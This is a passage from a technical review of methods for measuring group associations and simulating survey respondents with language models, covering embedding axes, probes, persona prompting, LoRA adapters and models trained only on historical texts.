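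In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between axes correlated at .76 with the survey's correlations between scales. Using words' positions on the axes instead gave a correlation of .82 for the survey words and .73 for the whole vocabulary, so the pattern isn't limited to the words in the survey. The match was incomplete, since the second component, which ran from "spicy" to "plain", was closer to vibrancy than to potency.

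Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline also tried whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between dimensions across the vocabulary. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Some of the overlap between axes is therefore meaningful, and a researcher who removes it to get cleaner axes may lose what they set out to measure.

Input embeddings are easy to extract and don't require choosing a prompt or layer. But no prompt can change them, so they can only show a model's default associations. Researchers need the later layers to study how a persona changes those associations.

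### Trained probes

An axis comes directly from the antonyms the researcher picks. A probe is a small classifier that learns a direction from examples. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, used probes to look for preferences between social groups that models declined to state. They asked thirteen models which of two words was more positive, took the hidden states of both words, and fitted a direction θ:

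$$P(\text{happy over sad}) = \sigma\big(\theta\cdot(h_{\text{happy}}-h_{\text{sad}})\big)$$

Here *h* is a word's hidden state, and σ turns any number into a probability, as in word2vec. Separate probes were trained on emotions, on moral and immoral actions, and on pairs of numbers, then applied to countries, religions and political ideologies. On held-out pairs from the training topics, the probes made 27% fewer errors than a cosine rule based on WEAT. They worked best on layers between 30% and 60% of the way through the model.

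In Mistral 7B, the probes favoured European over African countries in 65.6% of pairs, and left-wing over right-wing ideologies in 59.6%. The most convincing check compared GPT-J, an older model, with a version trained further on 4chan's far-right politics board. The probes favoured left-wing ideologies in 71.3% of pairs in the original model but only 44.7% in the retrained version, so they were evidently sensitive to the views in the training text.

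The individual percentages are harder to interpret. Each is an average over three probes, one of which learned to pick the larger of two numbers, and it isn't clear what it means for that probe to pick Christianity over Islam. The significance test also treats pairs as independent, but the 7,866 country pairs are made from only 57 Eastern and 138 Western countries, so the test makes small differences look more certain than they are.

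A probe can also learn something that merely appears alongside the intended concept in its training examples. An axis has the same weakness if its antonyms differ in more than one way, but a reader can at least inspect its twenty words. The models Tang and colleagues tested are now old, so the results are mainly useful for demonstrating the method.

### Do answers and hidden states agree?

Schiekiera and colleagues tested how well a model's answers reflect its internal geometry. In a forced-choice task, each model picked the two words most closely related to a given word from a list of 16. After 313 rounds, every word had appeared with every other. In a free-association task, the model responded to each word 126 times, giving five words of its own each time. The researchers counted two words as similar if the model gave similar responses to them.

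These similarities partly matched those in the model's hidden states, and how closely depended on the task. The correlation was .43 for forced choice and .18 for free association. It was probably higher for forced choice because the responses to every word came from the same fixed list, while free associations were scattered over many different words.

Other models' hidden states were a much better predictor, with a correlation of .74. Schiekiera and colleagues explained 56.9% of the variation in similarities between new words using other models' hidden states and two standard embeddings. Adding the model's own answers raised this only to 58.7%. For a closed model, the hidden states of open models may therefore be more useful than its own answers for estimating how it represents general word meanings. This may not hold for stereotypes, because developers train their models to handle them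 in different ways.

### Whose meanings the benchmark measures

The benchmark is the average rating from a survey sample that approximately represents the US population. Matching it shows that a model has learned meanings that Americans broadly share, but not that it has learned any group's perspective.

Suppose two groups of equal size rate a word *m* + *d* and *m* - *d*. The average is *m* however far apart the groups are. A model can match the average perfectly and contain no information about *d*, which is what someone studying group perspectives wants to know. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline left out the liberal–conservative scale because its ratings varied too much for a reliable average. Some of that variation may be disagreement between groups, which the method would need to capture.

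Splitting the existing survey by group would help only with large groups. Each word has about 24 ratings on each scale, so a group that makes up an eighth of the sample would supply about three of them. A benchmark for a smaller group needs a new survey with enough of its members, and the survey should include words they are likely to rate differently from other people.

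## Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group

The measurements of language models described so far capture default associations. Persona prompting is the simplest way to look for a particular group's perspective. The researcher describes a person or group in the prompt and asks the model to answer accordingly. A careful study has six steps:

1. Choose survey questions that members of the group have already answered.
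2. Describe the group, or one of its members, in the prompt.
3. Add the question and its options in the survey's own words, and specify the format of the answer.
4. Collect answers from many simulated respondents, or ask for one estimate of how the whole group would answer.
5. Repeat with other wordings and with the options in reverse order.
6. Compare the result with the group's real answers, and with the model's answers to the same prompt without the persona.

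### Writing the prompt

The description can take several forms. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tried three: an answer to an earlier multiple-choice question about the respondent, a short free-text biography, and an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) used a first-person backstory for each of thousands of real survey participants. One backstory describes a young, white, upper-class man who is conservative and strongly Republican. The text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", which the model completes.

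Prompts can also describe the survey's background and give facts relevant to the question, such as a household's electricity use. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) included both. Adding five worked examples raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions across four older models only slightly, from 44.5% to 45.3%.

Many models accept a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, as well as a user prompt. The persona can go in either, but a study should use the same one throughout, because moving the text could change the answers. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) put the persona in the user prompt and only formatting instructions in the system prompt.

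Researchers also choose the language of the prompt. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested seven models with prompts in eight languages. It used only countries where the World Values Survey had a questionnaire in a single language, because human answers from other countries might not represent the speakers of any one language.

### Collecting and scoring the answers

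Members of a group disagree with each other, so the researcher needs a distribution of answers. There are four common ways to get one:

- Read the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token, and rescale them to add up to 1.
- Run the prompt many times and count the answers.
- Ask for a string of, say, 30 answers from different members of the group.
- Ask what percentage of the group would choose each option.

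The last of these asks for a description of the group, while the others simulate its members.

Researchers often score the result with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares for each option. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, but it ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both get the worst score.

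The Wasserstein distance *W* counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, which is one step for the first model and three for the second. Santurkar and colleagues convert it to an alignment score, where *N* is the number of options:

$$\text{alignment} = 1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

The first model scores .67 and the second 0.

### Algorithmic fidelity

Early critics often treated bias in a language model as a single flaw running through all its output. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, contained many biases, each typical of a different part of the population, and that a suitable prompt could select among them. They use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model mirrors the relations among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in real groups. They propose four criteria for it:

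1. People can't tell the model's answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
2. Readers can infer from an answer what kind of person was supposed to have given it (backward continuity).
3. The answer follows naturally from the persona (forward continuity).
4. The answers show the same relations among ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data (pattern correspondence).

They set no numerical thresholds, and ask instead for repeated support across groups, measures and data sources.

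The people whose writing GPT-3 learned from were not a cross-section of American voters. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of backstories *b* from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and only the answers from the model:

$$P(\text{vote})=\sum_b P_{\text{model}}(\text{vote}\mid b)\,P_{\text{survey}}(b)$$

They call this "silicon sampling". It corrects for the wrong mix of people, but not for wrong answers about any particular kind of person.

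For the first two criteria, GPT-3 and real people with matching profiles each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by people. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

GPT-3 also correctly predicted how 85% to 89% of individual respondents had voted in three presidential elections. However, the backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict a person's vote. The predictions were right for 97% of strong partisans, but for independents they were little better than chance, at 59% in 2012, 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020. Independents are the clearest test of what the rest of the backstory contributes, and it added little, though Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard for anyone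 to predict.

The test of pattern correspondence used twelve questions from the 2016 survey. GPT-3 predicted a respondent's answer to one question from their real answers to the other eleven. Argyle and colleagues then calculated Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the answers to two questions are associated, from 0 to 1. The values for GPT-3's answers differed from the human values by an average of only -.026. Positive and negative errors can cancel in that average, but mostly the same pairs of questions had strong or weak associations in both sets of answers. Each comparison paired one simulated answer with a real one, so the test doesn't show whether several simulated answers fit together.

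### Whose opinions a model gives by default

Santurkar and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public, and with 60 groups within it, on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. With no persona, every model's answers were further from those of the public as a whole than any of the 60 groups' answers were. For most models, the gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

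Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful, seemed to make the match worse. OpenAI's davinci, trained only on internet text, had alignment scores of .772 with very conservative people and .774 with liberals. The later text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored .661 and .721, so it was further from both groups, especially from the very conservative group. It typically gave a single option over 99% probability. One such option was approval of Joe Biden, which is the most common answer among liberals but leaves out those who disagree.

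Santurkar and colleagues then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models represented the groups better, but only modestly and by similar amounts for every group, so the groups they had represented worst were generally still represented less well than the others. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because the score for each question uses whichever of the three prompts came closest to the human answers, and a researcher without those answers couldn't choose the prompt that way.

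The two studies are compatible. Argyle and colleagues gave a model up to ten facts about a person, including party, and asked about that person's vote. Santurkar and colleagues named one attribute and asked 500 questions on a wide range of topics. A single attribute usually predicts those answers much less well than a fuller description predicts a vote.

### Describing a group works better than simulating it

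Santurkar and colleagues relied on token probabilities, which make models look worse than they are. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model to simulate a biased coin and gave it the exact probability of heads. The model's token probabilities for "H" and "T" were badly wrong, but it came much closer when it wrote out 30 simulated flips or stated the odds directly.

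They found the same ranking with opinion polls, international surveys and a new survey about books. These are the average total variation distances for three models:

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | .229 | .244 | .226 |
| String of 30 answers | .278 | .328 | .325 |
| Token probabilities | .550 | .495 | not tested |

Giving every option an equal share would score .363, so the token probabilities were less accurate than a guess made with no knowledge of the group. The strings of answers are at some disadvantage because they are short, and even thirty random draws from a group's true distribution would differ from it by .115 on average.

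Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and, where a study needs individual answers, drawing them with a separate random sampler. This is good advice for single questions. But if the sampler draws the answer to each question separately, it can't produce realistic individuals, because the answers will be unrelated to one another.

A stated percentage is also an estimate about a group, which people can make too. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how various American groups would answer, their average error was .250, compared with .204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues don't find this reassuring, since nobody would base a social survey on people's guesses about each other. The model's training data may also have included published poll results, in which case its accuracy on an old survey is weak evidence of its accuracy on a new one.

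In the survey about books, a less openly political topic, models with a Democratic persona overstated Democrats' interest in reading. They answered "very unlikely to read" 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 33% and 12% for real Democrats. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. Including these answers worked better than a persona alone for every model except GPT-3.5, so researchers who have earlier survey data from the group should put some of it in the prompt.

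### Does a persona improve the answers?

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B on the same prompts with and without a persona. Each persona gave up to eight attributes of a real American respondent, such as age, education, income and religion. The test covered 31 questions from the World Values Survey and more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Personas did not clearly improve the answers overall, and in many cases made them significantly worse. Results for most questions barely changed, and the declines were concentrated in a few questions and in small subgroups. Both models are small, so this study alone would be weak evidence about stronger ones.

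In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) also tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared each model with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On questions from the US General Social Survey, the best result was a tie with the table. On World Values Survey questions from 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table, and the larger models were no more reliable. The table requires real answers, so it can't replace a survey that nobody has run, but the comparison shows how little the personas add when survey data already exist.

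The models reproduced answers for whole populations reasonably well. Their main error was to make demographics far too predictive. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

Such a figure can combine two errors. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages *d* above and *d* below the middle, and the standard deviation within each is *s*. Group membership then explains this share of the variation:

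$$\eta^2=\frac{d^2}{d^2+s^2}$$

With *d* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8, the share is 1.5%. Tripling *d* raises it to only 12%, but if *s* also falls to 0.2, the share rises to 69%. A model can therefore greatly exaggerate a group's importance by making its members too alike, even if it overstates the gap between groups much less.

The gaps were also too large by a factor of two to four. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to decide which group a campaign should target, they chose the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

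More detailed personas don't necessarily help. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers. Thirty simulated respondents per group each gave a distribution of answers, and the researchers averaged these distributions. Personas built from data outside the target survey rarely did better than naming one attribute, such as "You are Male", largely because the model had often guessed the person's demographics wrongly. Assigning personas to the correct groups substantially improved the match, as did building them from answers to other questions in the same survey.

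With their simplest prompts, the average distance on the General Social Survey was .169 with no context, .160 when the prompt named only the country and .151 when it named one attribute. Naming the attribute gave a smaller distance than naming the country in only two of five surveys, and never by more than .01. Groups defined by a single attribute often answer much like the country as a whole, so a model can score well without capturing what is distinctive about any of them.

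### Differences between groups

Testing the difference between groups directly is therefore better. Li and colleagues did this for loneliness, measured on a scale from 3 to 9. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults aged 18 to 34 report more loneliness than those over 65. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's. For each model, the first figure comes from simulated respondents and the second from stated distributions.

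| | Survey | Mistral Small 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | -1.00 | 0.93 / -0.08 | -0.93 / -0.37 | -0.23 / -0.95 |
| Italy | -0.89 | 1.23 / 0.05 | -0.86 / -0.31 | 0.65 / -0.85 |
| Poland | -1.10 | 1.37 / -0.14 | -0.63 / -0.41 | 0.39 / -0.59 |
| Sweden | -1.30 | 0.03 / -0.06 | -0.74 / -0.23 | -0.47 / -0.69 |

Mistral's simulated respondents clearly reversed the gap in three countries and Terra's in two, mainly because the simulated older people were much too lonely. This fits the stereotype that older people are lonely, but the study can't establish that the stereotype was the cause.

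When asked for a distribution instead of simulated respondents, Terra came within .05 of the real gap in France and Italy. It evidently had better information about older people than its simulated respondents showed. Mistral's stated distributions also gave a more accurate gap than its simulations in every country.

DeepSeek's simulated gaps between younger and older adults were close to the actual gaps in France and Italy only because its errors for the two groups cancelled. In France, it put younger adults at 4.34 instead of 5.05 and older adults at 3.40 instead of 4.06. A study should report both group averages as well as the difference.

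### How the failures show

It's easy to miss that a model's answers vary too little, because their average can still be right. A group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as one in which everybody answers 3. Wang and colleagues found less variety in the models' free-text answers than in people's on nearly every measure. When they sorted 100 answers from GPT-4 into five categories, the answers usually covered only three. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Comparing the spread of the model's answers within each group to the spread in the survey will reveal this failure.

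Researchers can detect sensitivity to format only by varying the prompt. Li and colleagues used three introductions that differed little in meaning, such as "Answer the following survey as one adult" and "Take the perspective of one adult". Terra's simulated age gap in Sweden ranged from -1.70 to 0.90 depending on the introduction. In a small additional test in France, reversing the order of the options also changed the sign of Terra's gap. An average over several wordings is more reliable than a single one, but it hides this instability, so researchers should also report the result for each wording.

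Detecting an outsider's view of a group requires answers from both members and outsiders, which Wang and colleagues made possible by collecting human imitations. On political topics, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 26 for women. For White people, the count was 15 of 48 on political topics but 23 of 24 when the question was about being White. The risk of getting an outsider's view therefore depends on the question as well as the group.

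Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought answers closer to those of Black participants. This helped less with White personas. Unlike a label, a name often appears alongside text its owner wrote. Names can't help with identities they don't signal, such as disability.

### Speakers and non-speakers of Straattaal

A model's answer can be a caricature even when the prompt explicitly asks for a member's view. In the study of Straattaal described earlier, Oldenhof and colleagues had 20 speakers of this urban variety of Dutch and 42 non-speakers rate it and Standard Dutch on six attributes. They also gave seven models the same task, with an instruction to answer as someone who does, or does not, consider themselves a user of Straattaal.

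The table shows how much more stereotypical the non-speakers' ratings were than the speakers', in points on a 100-point scale. Negative numbers mean the speakers' ratings were more stereotypical.

| Straattaal's association with | People | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Being young | -7.3 | 14.1 |
| Low social class | -4.9 | 13.5 |
| A migration background | -10.0 | 13.2 |
| Being male | -7.9 | 21.9 |
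| The urban west of the Netherlands | 11.0 | -40.8 |
| Negative evaluation | 20.8 | 68.1 |

Among people, only the difference in evaluation was statistically significant. Speakers liked Straattaal more than non-speakers did but otherwise held much the same associations. The models' answers as speakers and as non-speakers differed significantly on all six attributes, and on five of them the difference was in the opposite direction from the one among people.

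When prompted to answer as speakers of Straattaal, all seven models also got the speakers' evaluation wrong, rating Straattaal above Standard Dutch. The human participants as a whole rated it 44 points below Standard Dutch, and the figures imply that even the speakers rated it lower on average. The prompt apparently led the models to answer as people loyal to Straattaal, while real speakers share some of the wider society's low opinion of it.

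With no instruction about group membership, the models' ratings were generally closer to the non-speaker version. For migration background and social class, the default and non-speaker ratings were statistically indistinguishable. The models therefore largely gave an outsider's view by default, and they gave an exaggerated insider's view when asked for one.

The human groups are small, so the exact differences between them are uncertain. Membership was also hard to determine. Of the 83 participants, 21 answered differently when asked a second time whether they used Straattaal, and Oldenhof and colleagues left them out of the comparison. The prompt doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it describes the respondent as either a user or a non-user.

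## Training a model on a group's texts or survey answers

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned, including outsiders' ideas about a group. Training changes the model's weights, so researchers can use it to add material from the group's own members. They can fine-tune an existing model on the group's writing or on its survey answers. The most expensive option is to train a new model from scratch on texts from a single period or community.

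### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model is costly and leaves the researcher with a full copy of the model for each group. Most studies therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here *B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank *r* is small, usually between 4 and 16 in the survey studies below. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *A* and *B* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

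Researchers call the trained pair of matrices an adapter. They can store one adapter per group and swap adapters in and out of the same base model. The base model's associations remain, so an adapted model's answers reflect both the group's data and what the model had already learned from other people's text.

### One adapter per group, from Reddit

Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023), in *OpinionGPT*, trained 11 adapters for Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta. The groups were Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals, conservatives, men, women, teenagers, people over 30 and "old people". The training text came from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman, where anyone can ask a question but the rules reserve the answers for members of the group. Haller and colleagues found 91 forums of this kind and used 13:

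1. They took the title of each post as a question and its most upvoted direct replies as answers.
2. They removed posts with images, replies that quoted other comments, and anything longer than 75 words.
3. They removed comments by people who had posted in related forums, such as both AskALiberal and AskConservatives.
4. They aimed for 20,000 question–answer pairs per group, though some forums were too small. AskAGerman supplied 11,000.
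5. They trained one adapter per group, with the forum's name in every prompt.

Each group's answers are at most 75 words long and total no more than 1.5 million words, which is too few to train a good static embedding. Fine-tuning can work with so little text because the base model was already trained on English text. For the same reason, the fine-tuned model's answers on topics that a forum rarely discusses will mostly reflect the base model's training.

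The adapters don't represent whole populations. Haller and colleagues caution that their "Americans" are really "Americans that post on this particular subreddit". The study's selection rules narrow the group further. Keeping the most upvoted replies drops unpopular opinions, and because anyone who reads a forum can vote, those replies reflect its audience's taste as well as its members' views. Removing people who post in both political forums probably removes some people with mixed views, which would make liberals and conservatives look further apart than they are.

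The groups also overlap. When asked about stricter gun laws, the "women" adapter answered as an Australian, presumably because Australian women had posted on the subject. A researcher could not use that answer to measure American women's views.

Haller and colleagues guided the system's development mostly by reading its answers, many of which sound right. For example, the German adapter's answers name Käsespätzle as a favourite food, and the conservative adapter's oppose stricter gun laws. Their quantitative test, which scored the attitudes expressed in each adapter's completions of Wikipedia sentences, was less reassuring. The liberal adapter had the highest share of negative completions for four of the five race and gender groups. This might come from arguments about discrimination, which contain many negative words whatever the writer's attitude, but the test can't show whether it does.

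Every prompt names a forum, so some of the differences between adapters could come from the prompt alone. Running the base model on the same prompts without an adapter would show how much the training added. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) has since compared ten of the adapters with matching World Values Survey respondents, including how their answers to different questions correlate.

### Training on answer distributions

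Survey answers come from known people, and a well-designed survey represents a population much better than a forum does. However, surveys cover only the questions they ask, so a model trained on the answers is useful mainly if it can generalise. A model that predicts a known group's answers to new questions may still fail to predict the answers of a group that was absent from training, and vice versa.

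Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave a model a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, then read the probability it assigned to each option. Training adjusted an adapter to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the group's real answers and these probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_a p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

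Here *p<sub>H</sub>*(*a*) is the share of the group that chose option *a*, and *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*a*) is the model's probability for it. Suppose 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no. The loss is 0 if the model matches these shares exactly, .02 if it gives each option a probability of 50%, and .31 if it gives "yes" 90%. Minimizing this loss therefore counteracts the overconfidence that training on human feedback tends to produce.

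A simpler approach trains the model to give only the group's most common answer. In this example, that pushes the model towards 100% "yes". This approach worked substantially worse when Suh and colleagues tried it. Their own loss needs only published percentages, not individual records. But it scores each question separately, so training doesn't reward the model for relating one opinion to another as people do.

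Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, income, party or religion. That makes about 70,000 pairs of a group and a question. They tested the models on two sets of questions that were not used in training: about 500 from other waves of the Pew panel, and 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better:

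| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, persona prompt | .173 | .170 | .153 | .138 |
| Pew, fine-tuned | .106 | .102 | .096 | .094 |
| GSS, persona prompt | .206 | .196 | .187 | .160 |
| GSS, fine-tuned | .121 | .113 | .115 | .096 |

The smallest model's persona answers were hardly better than giving every option an equal share, which would produce distances of .178 on the Pew questions and .208 on the GSS. Fine-tuning cut the distances by 32% to 42% and nearly eliminated the largest model's advantage on the Pew questions. The fine-tuned models' distances were still well above the roughly .03 between a random sample of the real respondents and the full group.

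This is good evidence of improvement on new questions, at least for American surveys. The three smaller models achieved 72% to 78% of their improvement with only a quarter of the training data, possibly because much of what they learned was general, such as how widely Americans' answers tend to spread.

### Groups absent from training

Fine-tuning on SubPOP also improved predictions for age groups, although none of its 22 groups is defined by age. For Llama 2 7B, the distance fell from .185 to .096 for people aged 18 to 29 and from .195 to .115 for those over 65. On average, for age groups, fine-tuning closed 44.7% of the gap between prompting and the best achievable score, compared with 46.7% for the groups used in training.

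As with persona prompts, a model could improve for almost any group just by moving closer to the general public, so these figures alone don't show that the model learned how age groups differ. Suh and colleagues therefore tested whether the group named in the prompt mattered. If it does, real postgraduates' answers should be closer to the model's predictions for postgraduates than to its predictions for people who left school early. The fine-tuned model showed this pattern across six education levels, four of which were missing from the training data. The base model did not.

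That is much stronger evidence, but the four education levels missing from the training data are closely related to the two it includes, "less than high school" and "college graduate". So the result doesn't establish that the model could predict the answers of a group that has little in common with any of the 22.

### When the correction reaches other groups

Training a model on a few groups can make it worse for the rest. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele, in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models to predict how people in 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States would rate the importance of God in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. The five groups predicted worst were all American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model.

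They then fine-tuned these two models on the five groups' most common answers to other World Values Survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. Training used about 1,200 examples for Bielik and 1,000 for Qwen, and took less than 15 minutes for each model. When they repeated the question about God, Bielik's average distance from the five American groups' real answers had fallen by 16.8%, while Qwen's distance from its five Chinese groups had risen by 13.9%.

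Large improvements and declines cancelled out across the 58 groups that the training did not target, so neither model's average changed significantly. Bielik improved by 10.4% for Slovak groups but became 50.2% worse for Chinese groups. After training, the five groups it did worst on were all groups of older Chinese people.

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the adapter raised Bielik's ratings for everyone. This made the ratings more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, whose average answers are 6.7 and 6.4, and less accurate for the Chinese, whose average is 2.8. They also attribute the improvement for the target groups to learning about American culture that carried over to a new topic. The evidence for that is weak, because an adapter that had only learned to give higher ratings would produce the same pattern. Of the 12 American groups left out of training, six improved and six got worse,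 but one would expect more to improve if Bielik had learned something about Americans in general.

The two explanations are hard to separate with only one test question. Adding a question on which Americans give lower numbers than Chinese respondents would help, because learning about Americans should then lower the model's ratings for Americans. Such a study should also report results for every group, since the overall average hid the most important effect.

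### One adapter per attribute

Training a separate adapter for every kind of person quickly becomes impossible. Eight attributes with a few values each, or 66 in the case of country, make 3.4 million combinations. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, instead trained one adapter for each value of each attribute, such as "female", "Japan" or "retired", and added the relevant ones together. Their system, PARADE, needs only 106 of these adapters plus a shared one:

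1. Train the shared adapter on survey questions paired with random valid answers, so that it learns the answer format and no opinions. Then freeze it.
2. For each real respondent, switch on the eight adapters that match the person's gender, age group, country, religion, education, marital status, employment and type of residence.
3. Train these eight together on the respondent's answers, with a penalty for duplicating what the shared adapter does.
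4. To simulate a new person, add up the matching adapters and ask the question with no persona in the prompt.

For a person with profile *g*, the weights are

$$W'(g)=W+\Delta W_{\text{shared}}+\sum_{(d,v)\in g} w_d\,\Delta W_{d,v}$$

where Δ*W<sub>d,v</sub>* is the adapter for value *v* of attribute *d*, and *w<sub>d</sub>* is a learned weight for the attribute as a whole. Cao and colleagues justify the addition by assuming that each attribute changes the odds of an answer by a fixed factor. If being a woman doubles the odds of "yes" and being retired triples them, being a retired woman multiplies them by six.

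Like adding word vectors for race and gender, this leaves out any effect that occurs only when attributes combine, such as a gender difference found only among retired people. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could still produce some interactions, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that PARADE doesn't represent them explicitly.

For the World Values Survey, they trained PARADE on 700 respondents and 207 questions, then tested it on other respondents and 51 other questions. The table gives the average distance between real and simulated answer distributions, followed by the percentage of individual answers predicted correctly:

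| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | .266 / 37.4% | .272 / 40.3% | .233 / 38.9% |
| One adapter, no demographics | .288 / 48.1% | .318 / 46.8% | .306 / 47.9% |
| CuMA (chooses among adapters by demographics) | .248 / 46.6% | .234 / 47.9% | .208 / 49.4% |
| PARADE | .172 / 48.4% | .176 / 48.9% | .131 / 47.7% |

PARADE's distributions were by far the closest to the real ones, but it was barely better at predicting individuals than a single adapter with no information about them. That adapter did poorly on distance because it gave almost everyone the same answer to a given question. When all the predictions for a question are identical, the distance between distributions equals the average size of the individual errors, and for Ministral the two figures were .306 and .308. Reading the adapter's probabilities, as Suh and colleagues did, might have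 produced a much more realistic spread without any demographics.

The distances also pool about 100 test respondents from many countries, so a low distance means the overall mix of answers was realistic, but not necessarily the answers of a particular group, such as Muslims or retired people. Training on 700 people from 66 countries leaves an average of about 11 per country, which is very little data for learning what distinguishes each country.

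Every test question was new, so the gains extend to unseen questions. Cao and colleagues also tested combinations of attributes that were missing from the training data, and the distances were about the same as in the main test (.169 for Llama and .172 for Qwen). This test was barely harder than the main one, because the 700 training respondents had 678 different profiles, and nearly anyone in the main test would also have had a new one. PARADE can't simulate a country or religion that was absent from training, because it has no adapter for it.

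### Models trained only on old texts

Bounded models are the closest successors to embeddings trained on one community's writing. They are trained from random weights, so they can't inherit modern associations from a base model. The best-known examples are historical. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie-1930 as one of the largest, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM.

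| | Talkie-1930 | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Training corpus | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| Dates of the texts | up to 1930 | 1700 to 1913 |
| Sources | books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law | over 99% books |

Very few communities have written 54 billion tokens, so this method suits historical periods and large language communities rather than small groups. Even these corpora are small by current standards, so the models trained on them are weak. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3% right and Talkie 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of that difference may reflect the modern wording and content of the questions.

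It is difficult to keep modern information out of a model trained on historical texts. Scanned books contain library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes by later editors, which Luo and colleagues tried to filter out. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI systems to read the scans, because these can insert present-day facts into old text. Talkie still learned some facts from after its intended period, and it correctly names the American president of 1936.

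Teaching a bounded model to hold a conversation is another source of leakage, because the usual methods rely on answers or feedback from modern models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues restricted each answer to words from a pre-1913 passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The answers therefore use historical vocabulary, but the questions may still reflect modern interests.

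### The cut-off is not the viewpoint

To check the cut-off, Luo and colleagues gave models descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how probable each model rated the text. The historical models gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-offs, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores changed comparatively little. This test indicates roughly where a model's knowledge ends, but not which period its language and assumptions come from. Most of TypewriterLM's texts date from 1800 to 1900, so its typical source is decades older than 1913.

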